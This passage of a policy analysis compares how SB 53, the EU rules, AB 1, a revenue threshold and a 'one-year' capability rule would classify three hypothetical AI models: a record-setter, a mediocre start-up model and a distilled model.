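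SB 53 and the one-year rule give opposite answers for all three models, because SB 53 depends on how much compute a developer used and the one-year rule depends on how good the resulting model was. These models are deliberately awkward cases. A leading model trained by a large company with 10^27 FLOP would qualify under all four rules.

The record-setting model falls outside SB 53 only because the law's threshold is 10^26 training operations. The EU and AB 1 use a lower threshold that includes it, but better algorithms will eventually make that threshold too high as well.

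The mediocre model exceeds every compute threshold. In the EU, the start-up could argue that a model two years behind the best does not have high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agreed, the result would be the same as under the one-year rule. SB 53 gives the start-up lighter duties because its revenue is low. Under AB 1 it would face the strongest duties, including evaluators inside the company, because it spends more than $100 million a year on research. Those duties are heavy for a company with a mediocre model, although a start-up with that much money might train a much better one next. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would exempt the start-up and cover the record-setter's developer.

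Only the one-year rule automatically includes the distilled model. Lowering the compute threshold below 10^24 FLOP would include it too, but a training run of that size cost only about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so the law would also apply to many harmless models. The distillation clause that New York dropped would not have covered it, because that clause applied only to models that cost more than $5 million to produce. A capability test would work if the small company had to run it, or if an agency tested the model after release. The Commission could also designate the model if someone alerted it.

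The answers also change at different times. If the best models kept improving at a steady pace, the distilled model would drop out of the one-year class after six months and the record-setter after a year. The record-setter would remain above the EU and AB 1 thresholds as long as they stayed the same, even if by then it was no better than a free chatbot.
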